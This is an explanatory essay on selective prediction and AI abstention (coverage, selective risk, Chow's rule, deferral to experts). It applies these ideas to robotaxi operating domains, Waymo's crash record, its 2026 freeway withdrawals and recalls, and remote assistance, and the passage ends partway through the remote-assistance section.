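# Limiting AI to Easy Cases and Leaving Hard Ones to People: Does It Make AI Safer?

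## How abstention works and when it lowers total risk

In machine learning, *selective prediction* means letting a model answer some cases and *abstain* on others, usually by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. A program that grades photographs of the eye may return a result for most patients and refer the rest to a doctor. Developers put similar limits on systems that act in the world. A driverless taxi, for example, may serve only one city and stay parked when it snows. Developers set these limits because a model that is right on almost all ordinary cases may fail on a large share of the rare, ambiguous or unfamiliar ones, called its *hard tail*. Leaving those cases to people seems like an obvious way to make the system safer.

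A hard case that the AI declines can still cause harm, whether someone else handles it or nobody does. *Total risk* is therefore the expected harm over all cases, both those the AI handles and those it declines.

An organisation with a new AI system can let it answer every case, let it answer only the cases it handles well, or not use it. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argued that AI researchers had mostly considered the first and last options, comparing the model's average error with the experts' and treating whichever did better as the right choice for every case. The middle option requires both a prediction and an estimate, for each case, of how well the model will do compared with the person it would replace.

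### Fixed limits and case-by-case abstention

A developer can decide which cases an AI will handle before the system starts work. For an automated vehicle, the limit is its *operating domain*, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers designed it to drive. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by using software tools, and a *scoped agent* is one that its developer has confined in advance to a fixed set of tasks, tools or permissions. Outsiders can read such a limit and check whether the system kept to it, but the limit is coarse. A street inside the domain can have a burst water main or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, while the vehicle could have handled many streets outside the domain without trouble.

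Case-by-case abstention works within whatever limits the developer has set. The model produces an answer and a score, and the software withholds the answer if the score is too low. In their survey of the field, *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) distinguish two reasons to withhold an answer. Some cases are ambiguous because the evidence supports more than one answer, and more training data would not settle them. Others are novel, such as a patient younger than anyone in the training data. The two kinds need different detectors, because a model can be highly confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. This weakness matters a good deal for language models.

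Abstention is for cases that the system might get wrong. It differs from a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent, because there the developer worries that the answer will be correct, and a more accurate model increases that worry.

### Coverage, selective risk and the curve that joins them

El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010) sets out the two quantities that researchers still use to describe a model that can abstain. Let g(x) equal 1 when the model answers case x and 0 when it abstains. *Coverage* is the average of g over all cases, which is the share of cases the model answers. *Selective risk* is the average of loss × g over all cases, divided by coverage. If every error counts as 1, selective risk is the model's error rate on the cases it answers.

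Lowering risk normally means lowering coverage, and the *risk-coverage curve* plots this trade-off. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes the usual procedure for a model that reads cervical smears. The researchers rank the test cases by the probability the model gives to its chosen class, keep the most confident fraction c, and compute the error rate among those. They repeat this for every c from a single case up to the whole set. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the same definitions for language models. A deployed system's threshold determines its point on the curve.

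Low selective risk is easy to get, since a model that declines every case makes no errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked how much coverage a model can keep while guaranteeing no errors. They assumed noiseless data, in which one of the candidate rules classifies every case correctly. Their strategy keeps every rule that fits the training data and answers only where all those rules agree. With a finite number of candidate rules, the share of cases it declines shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. With infinitely many, this is not guaranteed. Even for rules as simple as a straight line between two classes, they constructed data on which a learner that guarantees zero error must decline every case. Pushing errors close to zero can therefore eliminate most of the coverage, even without noise.

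Real models do worse than they would with a perfect ranking. Suppose a model is right on a share *a* of all cases. If its scores placed every correct answer ahead of every wrong one, it could answer without error up to coverage *a*, and beyond that its accuracy would fall as *a*/c. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured the distance between this ideal and actual curves and traced it to five sources:

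- noise in the cases themselves, which no model can remove;
- a model too weak for the task;
- scores that rank the cases in the wrong order;
- chance variation in small samples;
- a remainder that covers imperfect training and differences between the test data and the data met in use.

The most practical finding is that common calibration methods do little to help a model choose which cases to answer. Calibration adjusts scores so that answers given with 80% confidence, for example, are right about 80% of the time. The common methods stretch or compress the scores but leave their order almost unchanged, so at any given coverage (the share of cases answered), the model answers nearly the same cases and makes nearly the same errors. Methods that reordered the cases, for instance by drawing on more of the model's internal features or by combining several models, produced fewer errors at the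 same coverage.

Selective risk is also a poor summary of a whole system because it covers only the cases the model answers. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposed tracking the probability that a case is both answered and wrong, which equals coverage × selective risk. It called these errors silent failures because nothing alerts anyone to them. Scoring 13 confidence measures by the average of this probability over all thresholds changed their ranking substantially on five of six data sets, so a developer who relies on the older metric may well choose the wrong measure.

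### Chow's rule

*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the classic rule for setting the threshold. Suppose an error has a loss of 1, a correct answer a loss of 0 and an abstention a loss of d. If the model gives its most likely class a probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the model should abstain when 1 − p exceeds d. With d = 0.1, it answers only when it is at least 90% sure. With two classes and d at 0.5 or above, it never abstains, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least one half.

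In practice, it is hard to set d, the penalty for abstaining, because the harm of a missed tumour and ten minutes of a radiologist's time are measured in different units. Many developers instead fix a target, such as an error rate of at most 2% on answered cases, or an answer in at least 80% of cases. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) proved that setting d or either kind of target leads to the same kind of strategy, which is to rank cases by expected loss and abstain on those above a threshold. A hospital that requires 80% coverage therefore implies a value for d, even if nobody there has calculated it.

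Chow's rule assumes that the model's probabilities are right and that the penalty for abstaining is the same for every case. Calibration does matter for the first assumption, since an overconfident model will compare the wrong number with d and answer too often. The second may hold for a machine that sets aside unreadable envelopes for hand sorting, but it fails when the human sorter also struggles with the cases the machine can't handle.

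### Deferring to someone in particular

The *fallback* is whoever or whatever handles a case after the AI declines it, and it may be nobody. *Deferral* is abstention that passes the case to a named person or another system. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) studied *learning to defer*, in which a model is trained with a particular expert in mind. They defined the system's loss as the model's loss on the cases it keeps plus the expert's loss on the cases it hands over. When all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that case. If consulting the expert also takes time or money, that counts against deferring.

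Chow's fixed d becomes the fallback's expected loss on each case plus a penalty for handling it, so it can vary from case to case. If this sum is the same for every case, the problem reduces to Chow's. The change alters which cases are worth declining. For example, a blurred scan may be so hard that both the model and the doctor would be guessing. Sending it to the doctor then gains nothing and uses up the doctor's time.

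The option to defer also changes what the model should learn. Mozannar and Sontag give a toy example with two groups of cases, an expert who is perfect on the larger group, and a model that can only separate classes with a straight line. If the model is trained on all the cases, it tries to fit both groups and probably fails to separate the classes in either. If it is trained together with the rule for deferring, it can ignore the larger group and do as well as possible on the smaller one. A model trained this way depends on the expert, and if the expert leaves or becomes careless, the model has not learned to handle the cases it was trained to defer.

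Later methods allow for several experts with different fees and send each case to the one with the lowest expected loss plus fee. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds a choice of what information to send with the case. An expert who would do worse unaided can become the best choice if a further test result lowers their expected loss by more than the test's fee.

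All of this requires an estimate of how well the expert will do on each case, and the data usually come from experts handling the ordinary mix of cases. Once the AI is in place, experts see mostly hard cases, and people may also behave differently when they learn that the AI has abstained.

### The accounting identity

The system loss adds up two kinds of cases, and splitting it between them gives an identity that holds for any abstaining system:

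**total risk = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × the fallback's risk on declined cases**

The first product is the silent-failure rate of Traub and colleagues, and evaluations of a model on its own measure only this product. Raising the threshold lowers it or leaves it unchanged, because the model answers fewer cases. The declined cases move into the second product, where the outcome depends on the fallback. If the cost of handling a case counts as harm, it belongs in the second product too.

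Sometimes there may be nobody available to take a case the model declines, or no time to hand it over. Ruggieri and Pugnana list medical emergencies, collision detection and aircraft autopilots among the situations where abstaining or deferring would do harm, and suggest that the system should instead give its output and report how uncertain it is. Total risk is also a sum over everyone, so it can fall while some people become worse off. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite earlier work in which abstention raised average accuracy on the answered cases but widened the accuracy gap between social groups. People whose cases the model declines may also wait longer for a decision or never get one.

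### An invented example

In this made-up example, 900 of 1,000 cases are easy and 100 are hard. People get 2% of the easy cases wrong and 20% of the hard ones. The AI gets 1% of the easy cases wrong and 40% of the hard ones. All errors are equally bad, and handling a case costs nothing.

| Arrangement | Errors on easy cases | Errors on hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People handle everything | 18 | 20 | 38 |
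| The AI handles everything | 9 | 40 | 49 |
| The AI takes the easy cases, people the hard ones | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| The same, but the AI keeps 20 hard cases | 9 | 24 | 33 |

In this example, full automation produces more errors than no automation, and a perfect split produces fewer than either. The split has a coverage of 0.9 and a selective risk of 1%, and people's risk on the declined cases is 20%, so the identity gives a total risk of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029, or 29 errors in 1,000 cases.

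The split produces nine fewer errors than people alone, but only if people do as well on the hard cases as they did before. If their error rate on those cases rises from 20% to 29%, the split produces 9 + 29 = 38 errors, as many as people alone. The AI's own figures would not show this, because its selective risk would still be 1%. If there is no fallback, and each unanswered case does as much harm as an error, the total harm is equivalent to 109 errors.

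The last row of the table adds *undetected hard cases*, which the system wrongly treats as easy and handles itself. The AI keeps 20 of the 100 hard cases and gets eight of them wrong. People receive the other 80 and get 16 wrong. The total is 33 errors, and people's break-even error rate on the cases they receive drops to about 26%, because the AI's errors on the hard cases it keeps offset part of the gain. Each hard case the AI keeps adds 0.2 errors on average, so if people's error rate stays at 20%, the advantage disappears once the AI keeps 45 of them.

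Declining easy cases by mistake adds fewer errors than accepting hard ones. If the AI declines all the hard cases and 100 easy ones, total errors rise only from 29 to 30. But people must then handle 200 cases instead of 100, which takes more of their time and, if it makes them hurry, may add far more than one error.

With the same numbers, a constant d can lead to more errors. A developer might set d to people's average error rate, 3.8%. Chow's rule then sends every hard case to people, because the AI's error rate on those cases, 40%, is far above 3.8%. It would do so even if people got 45% of them wrong, and the split would then produce 54 errors, five more than the AI alone. Comparing the AI's error rate with people's on each case, here 40% with 45%, would leave the hard cases to the AI.

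Raghu and colleagues found a gain of this kind in real photographs used to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Doctors working alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and an algorithm that graded every image had a rate of about 4%. Splitting the images between them lowered the rate to about 3.5%. Although the algorithm was better on average, the doctors were less likely to be wrong on about 5% of the images, and part of the improvement came from giving them images like these. The rest came from having doctors grade each remaining image more times, since they did the same total number of gradings on fewer images. A hospital that used the algorithm to cut its doctors' hours would lose the benefit of those extra gradings.

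Choosing which images to leave to the doctors was the weak point. Results were much better when the researchers sorted images by the true difference between the doctors' and the algorithm's error rates than when they used predicted differences, but no working system could know the true difference. Even so, a simple uncertainty score picked out 35% of the images on which the algorithm made no errors, and a model built to predict errors raised that to 44%. The researchers simulated the doctors' answers using gradings already on file, so the study could not measure any change in how doctors work once an algorithm has taken the easy images.

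### The mismatched comparison

In the invented example, the AI errs on 1% of the easy cases and people err on 2% of them, so the AI makes half as many errors on the cases it handles. A vendor could make it look almost four times as safe by truthfully reporting its 1% error rate beside people's 3.8%, which includes the hard cases the AI never handles. Comparing people's error rates before and after deployment is misleading for the same reason. Once they handle only hard cases, their recorded error rate rises from 3.8% to 20%, even though they are as careful as before.

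Driving statistics provide a real example. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while a driver supervises, and in 2018 the company began publishing crash rates with and without it. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) compared the roads behind the two figures. Drivers using Autopilot covered 93% of their miles on roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more, which the analysis treated as freeways, compared with 30% for Teslas with only their active safety features on. In a large US study of everyday driving, people crashed about twice as often per mile off the freeway as on it. After Goodall adjusted for road type, a claimed 43% reduction in crashes shrank to 10%. The 10% is approximate because the road shares came from a study with only 25 Autopilot-equipped Teslas, but studies of similar systems in other makes found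 a similar skew towards fast roads.

A fair comparison uses crash rates from the same type of road. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), at the robotaxi company Waymo, published crash rates for human drivers that separate freeways from surface streets. Tesla has since split some of its figures in the same way. EVWire (2026) relayed the company's European results for FSD (Supervised), its more capable driver-assistance system, from April 10 to July 26. Across all roads, Teslas had one collision per 6.8 million miles with the system on and one per 1.3 million when driven manually, a ratio of 5.3. At the manual rate for each type of road, the miles driven with the system on would have produced about 26 collisions. Six were recorded, which lowers the ratio to 4.3. In this case the system still has the lower collision rate after the adjustment, but six collisions is a small sample, and a driver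 was supervising throughout.

Dividing roads into two categories may still be too coarse. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, objected that Tesla's highway figures could compare limited-access highways with rural state routes, which are much more dangerous. Drivers also choose when to switch such a system on, and if they take over before a difficult junction, the hard miles are counted as manual driving whatever the road type.

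Three questions about any real deployment follow from the identity. Does the system recognise its hard cases, or does it handle many of them itself? Who receives the cases it declines? Are those people better or worse able to handle them than they were before the AI took the rest?

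## Robotaxis limited to chosen roads and conditions

Robotaxis rely mainly on limits set before any trip begins. The operator chooses the streets, speeds and weather in which the car may drive, regulators approve the choice, and the service turns down trips that would go beyond it. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published detailed crash figures for cars driving within such limits, and the figures are very good. But in November 2026, a year after it first carried the public on freeways, Waymo had to take its cars off every freeway in the United States because they kept driving into closed lanes.

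### The operating domain and the safe stop

The operating domain is a concept from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A maker can limit the domain by road, speed, weather and time of day, and can rule out particular features of the road or traffic. Robotaxis are at Level 4, where the system does all the driving inside its domain and handles its own failures there. A Level 5 system would drive wherever a competent person could.

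When a Level 4 car is about to leave its domain, or when something breaks, it has to reach what J3016 calls a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. No passenger has to take the wheel. Depending on the design and the situation, the car may pull off the road or stop in its lane.

This stop is a form of abstention, and how dangerous it is depends on the road. A car that stops on a residential street is a nuisance, but one that stops in a freeway lane may have traffic approaching from behind at 65 miles per hour. The penalty for abstaining, which is constant in Chow's rule, is therefore much higher on some roads than on others.

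The car must detect that it has reached the edge of its domain before it can stop. A city boundary is easy to detect because the car can compare its position with a map. Other limits are harder to detect because conditions change. Rain can get heavier during a trip, and a road crew can close a lane overnight. If the domain excludes construction sites but the car fails to recognise one, it drives on without beginning a safe stop, and the exclusion does nothing to keep it out of a hard case.

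A robotaxi can also recognize a hard case and still handle it badly. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, Waymo said its cars on faster roads might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop.

### How Waymo's domain has changed

Waymo started with small areas and expanded them. In 2018, according to Automotive Fleet, it limited its driverless test cars in California to parts of Mountain View and four neighbouring towns, and promised to expand as it gained experience. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that by the autumn of 2025 Waymo's permits covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and most of the city of Los Angeles. On November 21, 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger area in both northern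 and southern California. The California Public Utilities Commission also regulates service to paying passengers, and Waymo was still seeking approval of an updated passenger safety plan for the wider area in the summer of 2026, according to a letter from CPUC (2026).

Waymo's cars had driven on California highways for years before the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A year later, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) listed freeway service in five of the company's 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

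Waymo, by contrast, tightened its weather limits and updated its cars' maps while it worked on a permanent fix for the flooding problem. NHTSA records that every affected car had these changes by April 20, 2026. A company can narrow its cars' operating domain in days, so this is a convenient first response to any fault that engineers do not yet know how to fix.

California also lets emergency officials narrow the area where robotaxis operate. Under rules adopted in 2026, officials can electronically order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Such an order can keep cars away from hazards that can't be mapped in advance, such as a fire, but only if an official remembers to send it while responding to the emergency.

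### The crash record inside the domain

Waymo's online safety hub covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Compared with people driving the same distance in the same cities, Waymo's cars were in 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (55 fewer), 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle (357 fewer) and 82% fewer that injured anyone (841 fewer). The counts include every crash, regardless of who was at fault. For crashes with any reported injury, the cities compare as follows.

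| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rate varies little between cities, but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Most of the variation in the last column therefore comes from the human benchmark, so it matters how Waymo's researchers built it.

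The human benchmark uses police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts usually have more crashes per mile. The human rate for injury crashes is also adjusted upward to account for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police. The rates for airbag and serious-injury crashes have no such correction, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly unfair to Waymo.

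The benchmark therefore matches place and road type fairly well, but other conditions less well. It does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and it accounts for weather only through location. When a storm keeps Waymo's cars parked, human drivers' crashes in that storm still count towards the human rate, so the comparison is slightly mismatched. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

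None of this looks large enough to account for the gap. Waymo's cars would be no safer than people only if the estimated human injury rate were more than five times the true rate. The serious-injury result is less certain because it rests on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. But even nine such crashes would have been 84% fewer than predicted.

Waymo's hub does not show how safe its cars are on freeways. It compares them with human drivers on surface streets, and Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The hub does not make clear whether the 271.3 million miles include freeway miles. If they do, Waymo is comparing a crash rate based partly on freeway miles with a human rate from riskier streets. The error would probably be small. Suppose a fifth of the miles were on freeways and people crash half as often there,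 roughly the ratio in the driving study that Goodall used. The right human rate would then be a tenth lower, and the reduction in airbag crashes would shrink from 82% to about 80%. Scanlon and colleagues have already published human crash rates for freeways, so Waymo would only need to add its own freeway crashes and miles to make the comparison possible.

### Types of crash

Companies other than Waymo rarely publish their mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, instead compared the mix of crash types. Operators of automated vehicles must report crashes to NHTSA, and Jang collected 2,450 of these crashes from 2021 to 2026. Jang used a language model to sort the written descriptions into the categories used in a national sample of human drivers' crashes. That sample ends in 2024, which left 828 automated-vehicle crashes for the comparison,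 up to 576 of them in driverless cars. Waymo accounted for at least 79% of the driverless crashes.

Two types of crash made up a smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, and 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for single-vehicle crashes. The ranges reflect different rules for deciding which minor crashes a person would have reported to the police. The single-vehicle result is better supported, because correcting for the language model's sorting mistakes strengthened it, whereas Jang could not directly check the coding of turns across a path.

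The driverless cars have largely stopped causing certain crashes, but they remain exposed to other people's mistakes. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, they hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two happen equally often. Waymo's hub shows the same pattern, with injury crashes down 96% at intersections but only 48% in front-to-rear collisions.

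Jang also found that empty cars explain part of the apparent gap in injuries. About half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passenger, so there were fewer people to hurt, and this accounted for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injured someone. Waymo answers this objection by noting that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. Jang cites an outside estimate, by Teoh and colleagues in 2026, that put Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. That reduction is still large, though smaller than Waymo's headline figures, which cover a category with fewer mild crashes.

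### Predicting crashes in a new city

All of these figures come from roads that the operator had already judged its cars ready for. An insurer has to set a price before the cars arrive somewhere new, so it must estimate how far their past record applies there. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) tried to estimate this from 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The average of 5.59 crashes per million miles is much higher than the injury rates above because it includes minor crashes and those that were someone else's fault.

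Insurers usually blend a city's own record with the average for all cities:

**estimated rate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate**

The weight Z lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the cars drive more miles in a city. Austin, with about 7 million miles, had a Z of only 0.12, so its recorded rate of 10.15 became an estimate of 6.12, close to the average. Even Phoenix, with about 47 million miles, had a Z of only 0.46. A city where the cars have never driven has no record to blend, so Jang used data from existing cities according to how closely their streets, population and past crashes resembled the new city's.

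The forecasts were very uncertain. For Miami, the model gave a 95% chance that the rate would fall between 0.045 and 11.3 crashes per million miles, about a 250-fold range. The same range was 0.14 to 8.3 for Boston and 0.2 to 3.9 for Denver. The central estimates, between 0.7 and 1.2, also look too low, because they are well below the rate in every city where the cars already drive. The formula for new cities appears to leave out the effect of the software version, which the model estimated at roughly a factor of six for the version almost all the cars were running.

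Borrowing information from similar cities predicted outcomes in a left-out city no better than assuming that cities differ at random. Simulations suggested that detecting an advantage, if there is one, would take about twelve cities. Jang adds that the measure of similarity may miss dangers specific to automated vehicles, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles, and Waymo's freeway service encountered both.

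### The freeway withdrawals of 2026

Waymo had been offering public freeway rides for about five months when, on April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into a construction zone. The same thing happened five more times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars and staff handled planned closures like these. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction, and the company restricted freeway driving again the next day.

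Waymo gave two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and they sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car might enter a closed lane to avoid something that seemed more dangerous, even if it had recognised the cones, so better detection alone would not have fixed the problem.

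The recall covered 3,871 cars. New software recognized construction zones better, gave them a higher priority and slowed a car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let its remote staff do more if a car entered one. The cars began returning to freeways on June 25, and by June 29 every driverless car had the new software.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents involving Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On November 6, a car on Interstate 280 tried to overtake the California Highway Patrol during a traffic break, in which patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic while crews ahead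 clear debris or deal with an accident (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo car moved briefly onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on November 9.

On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. It called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said they had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. The ban covered both Waymo's commercial and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It became public on November 17, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

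Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two recalls that Waymo announced on November 20. The first concerned closed freeway lanes and covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. As of November 30, Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways and still had no permanent fix. The second concerned intersections where a police officer or emergency worker directs traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's signals and was then in a collision after something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on November 6.

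Waymo replied that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries and were "largely isolated". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway service, and that it continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Waymo also points to its 95% reduction in serious crashes. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has given no date for a decision.

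Outsiders can't easily judge whether the incidents were isolated. Waymo's filings list 13 entries into construction zones before the June software and 11 closed-lane incidents in less than six weeks that autumn. The fleet grew in between, and without freeway mileage nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate rose or fell. None of these incidents involved a crash, so the crash record would not include them. A car that drives at speed past people working on foot will usually miss them, so this could happen many times before the crash rate rose, and a regulator has good reason not to wait for that.

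### Why road type is a poor guide to difficulty

On freeways, Waymo's cars failed to handle temporary arrangements, such as cones, ramp signs and a weaving patrol car, that can appear on a road that was ordinary an hour earlier. Human drivers have few crashes per mile on freeways, where traffic moves in one direction and there are no junctions or pedestrians, so an operator choosing its domain from human crash rates might well have started there.

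The same kind of event happens on the streets where Waymo still operates. The hand-signal recall concerned intersections, which a freeway ban does not cover. Hogan argues that driving involves social interaction as well as following rules, and that people invent ways of taking turns when a traffic light fails or a tree blocks the road. If that is right, such hard cases can occur on every type of road, and restricting robotaxis to certain types will not exclude them all.

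A finer boundary would help with some of these cases. Highway agencies schedule most large closures, so an operator can route its cars around them without relying on the cars to recognise cones. Waymo's summer changes included a step of this kind, though its cars were in closed lanes again by the autumn. Traffic breaks are not scheduled, so the car has to identify each one on the spot. A fixed limit was supposed to make this kind of detection less important.

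When that detection fails, the operator has to exclude a much larger class of cases. Banning all freeway driving avoids the construction zones but also rules out many uneventful miles. In the invented example of the 1,000 cases, declining easy cases by mistake does little harm, provided that whoever receives them does reasonably well. With road workers' lives at stake and no working detector, the ban was sensible. How much was lost depends on what happened to the trips the robotaxis could no longer make.

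### Who drives the excluded trips

Someone who would have taken a robotaxi on the freeway can hire a human driver, drive themselves, take a train or stay at home. They can also take a slower Waymo ride on surface streets, which the company still offers. Nobody appears to have counted how many people choose each option.

The passengers who stay with Waymo probably lose time but little safety. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on surface streets in Waymo's benchmark, compared with 0.67 for Waymo's cars. If human drivers have about half as many on freeways, their rate there is roughly 1.9. On these rough figures, the detour would have to be almost three times as long as the freeway route before a human driver on the freeway became the safer choice. This comparison ignores that freeway crashes happen at higher speeds and may cause worse injuries.

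Whether people who drive or hire a driver are worse off depends on the baseline. Compared with the time before robotaxis, they are not, because the roads and their skills are the same. This differs from a hospital where an algorithm takes the easy scans and leaves a few doctors with a day of hard ones. When a freeway trip goes back to a human driver, that driver does not get a queue of difficult cases, and the trip was probably easy for a person. The division of work is favourable here because a patrol car's flashing lights confuse the software, while most drivers know to slow down and stay back.

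Some passengers are worse off than in October 2026, when the service was running. A passenger who has been drinking and now drives home is in more danger than before the ban, as is everyone else on the road. How much less safe the ban made such passengers depends on how well Waymo's cars drove on freeways, a figure the company has not published. Road crews and highway patrol officers, who had never chosen to take part, are better off.

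If robotaxis took over most ordinary trips, human drivers could become worse at the excluded ones. People who were driven everywhere in good weather would practice only in storms and on unfamiliar roads. That is a long way off, since Waymo has driven hundreds of millions of miles in cities where people drive billions, and nearly everyone still gets plenty of practice on easy roads.

Of the conditions robotaxis avoid, bad weather is the most likely to leave people with difficult driving, because a flooded road is dangerous for any driver. Someone who gave up their car because robotaxis were always available may find the service suspended when they need it most, and then borrow a car they rarely drive. Others will wait for the water to go down because no taxi is coming, which is safer than having a person or a robotaxi drive through it.

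## Robotaxis that ask remote workers for help

Even on its permitted streets, a robotaxi encounters situations that its software can't interpret with confidence, such as a van blocking the lane or a traffic light with no power. Ending the trip every time would make the service useless, so operators employ people elsewhere to give the car information or advice, which is called *remote assistance*. This is a narrow kind of deferral because the person helps with one question and the software still does the driving.

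The arrangement works only if the remote worker answers correctly and in time. In San Francisco in December 2025, workers answered too late, and in Austin three weeks later, a worker gave a wrong answer.

### How a request works

Seven companies described their systems in letters to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. His office published the letters in one file, which opens with Aurora's reply, Interiano's *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

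According to Waymo's letter, a car's software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help, even if it could proceed confidently without it. Nobody watches the car beforehand in case it gets into trouble. A dispatch system passes the request to a free worker certified for that type of question. After answering, the worker returns to the pool and may next advise a different car in a different city.

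Remote workers get their view of the scene from the car. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its tool shows workers the sights and sounds the software detects and the car's planned next action. Motional's workers get data from the outside cameras and sensors but nothing from inside the cabin. A Motional car stops safely, then sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the worker can approve or replace. For example, a worker might suggest two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area.

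Other requests are simpler, such as checking whether someone is still in a Waymo car or whether the last passenger left a mess. Tesla allows its workers to drive a car directly at up to 10 miles per hour, but only after other commands have failed. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

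All the companies stress that the car's software stays in control and can reject bad advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. This safeguard suits advice about where to drive, because the software can compare a path with what its sensors detect. It is much weaker for questions of fact. If the software requests help because it can't determine whether a light is flashing, it has little basis for rejecting the worker's answer.

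While a request is open, the software keeps working on the problem. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before a worker replies, and that the average reply takes "a matter of seconds". If the connection fails, the car should find a safe place to pull over.

### Who answers

In February 2026, about 70 workers were on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one worker for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Some cars will have been parked or charging. Rivers reported that the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November, but Waymo does not appear to have published a newer staffing figure.

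About half of Waymo's remote workers are in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half are in two cities in the Philippines. A team based only in the United States deals with collisions, police officers and towing. Workers in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English. Waymo trains them in local American road rules and retrains all its remote workers every six months.

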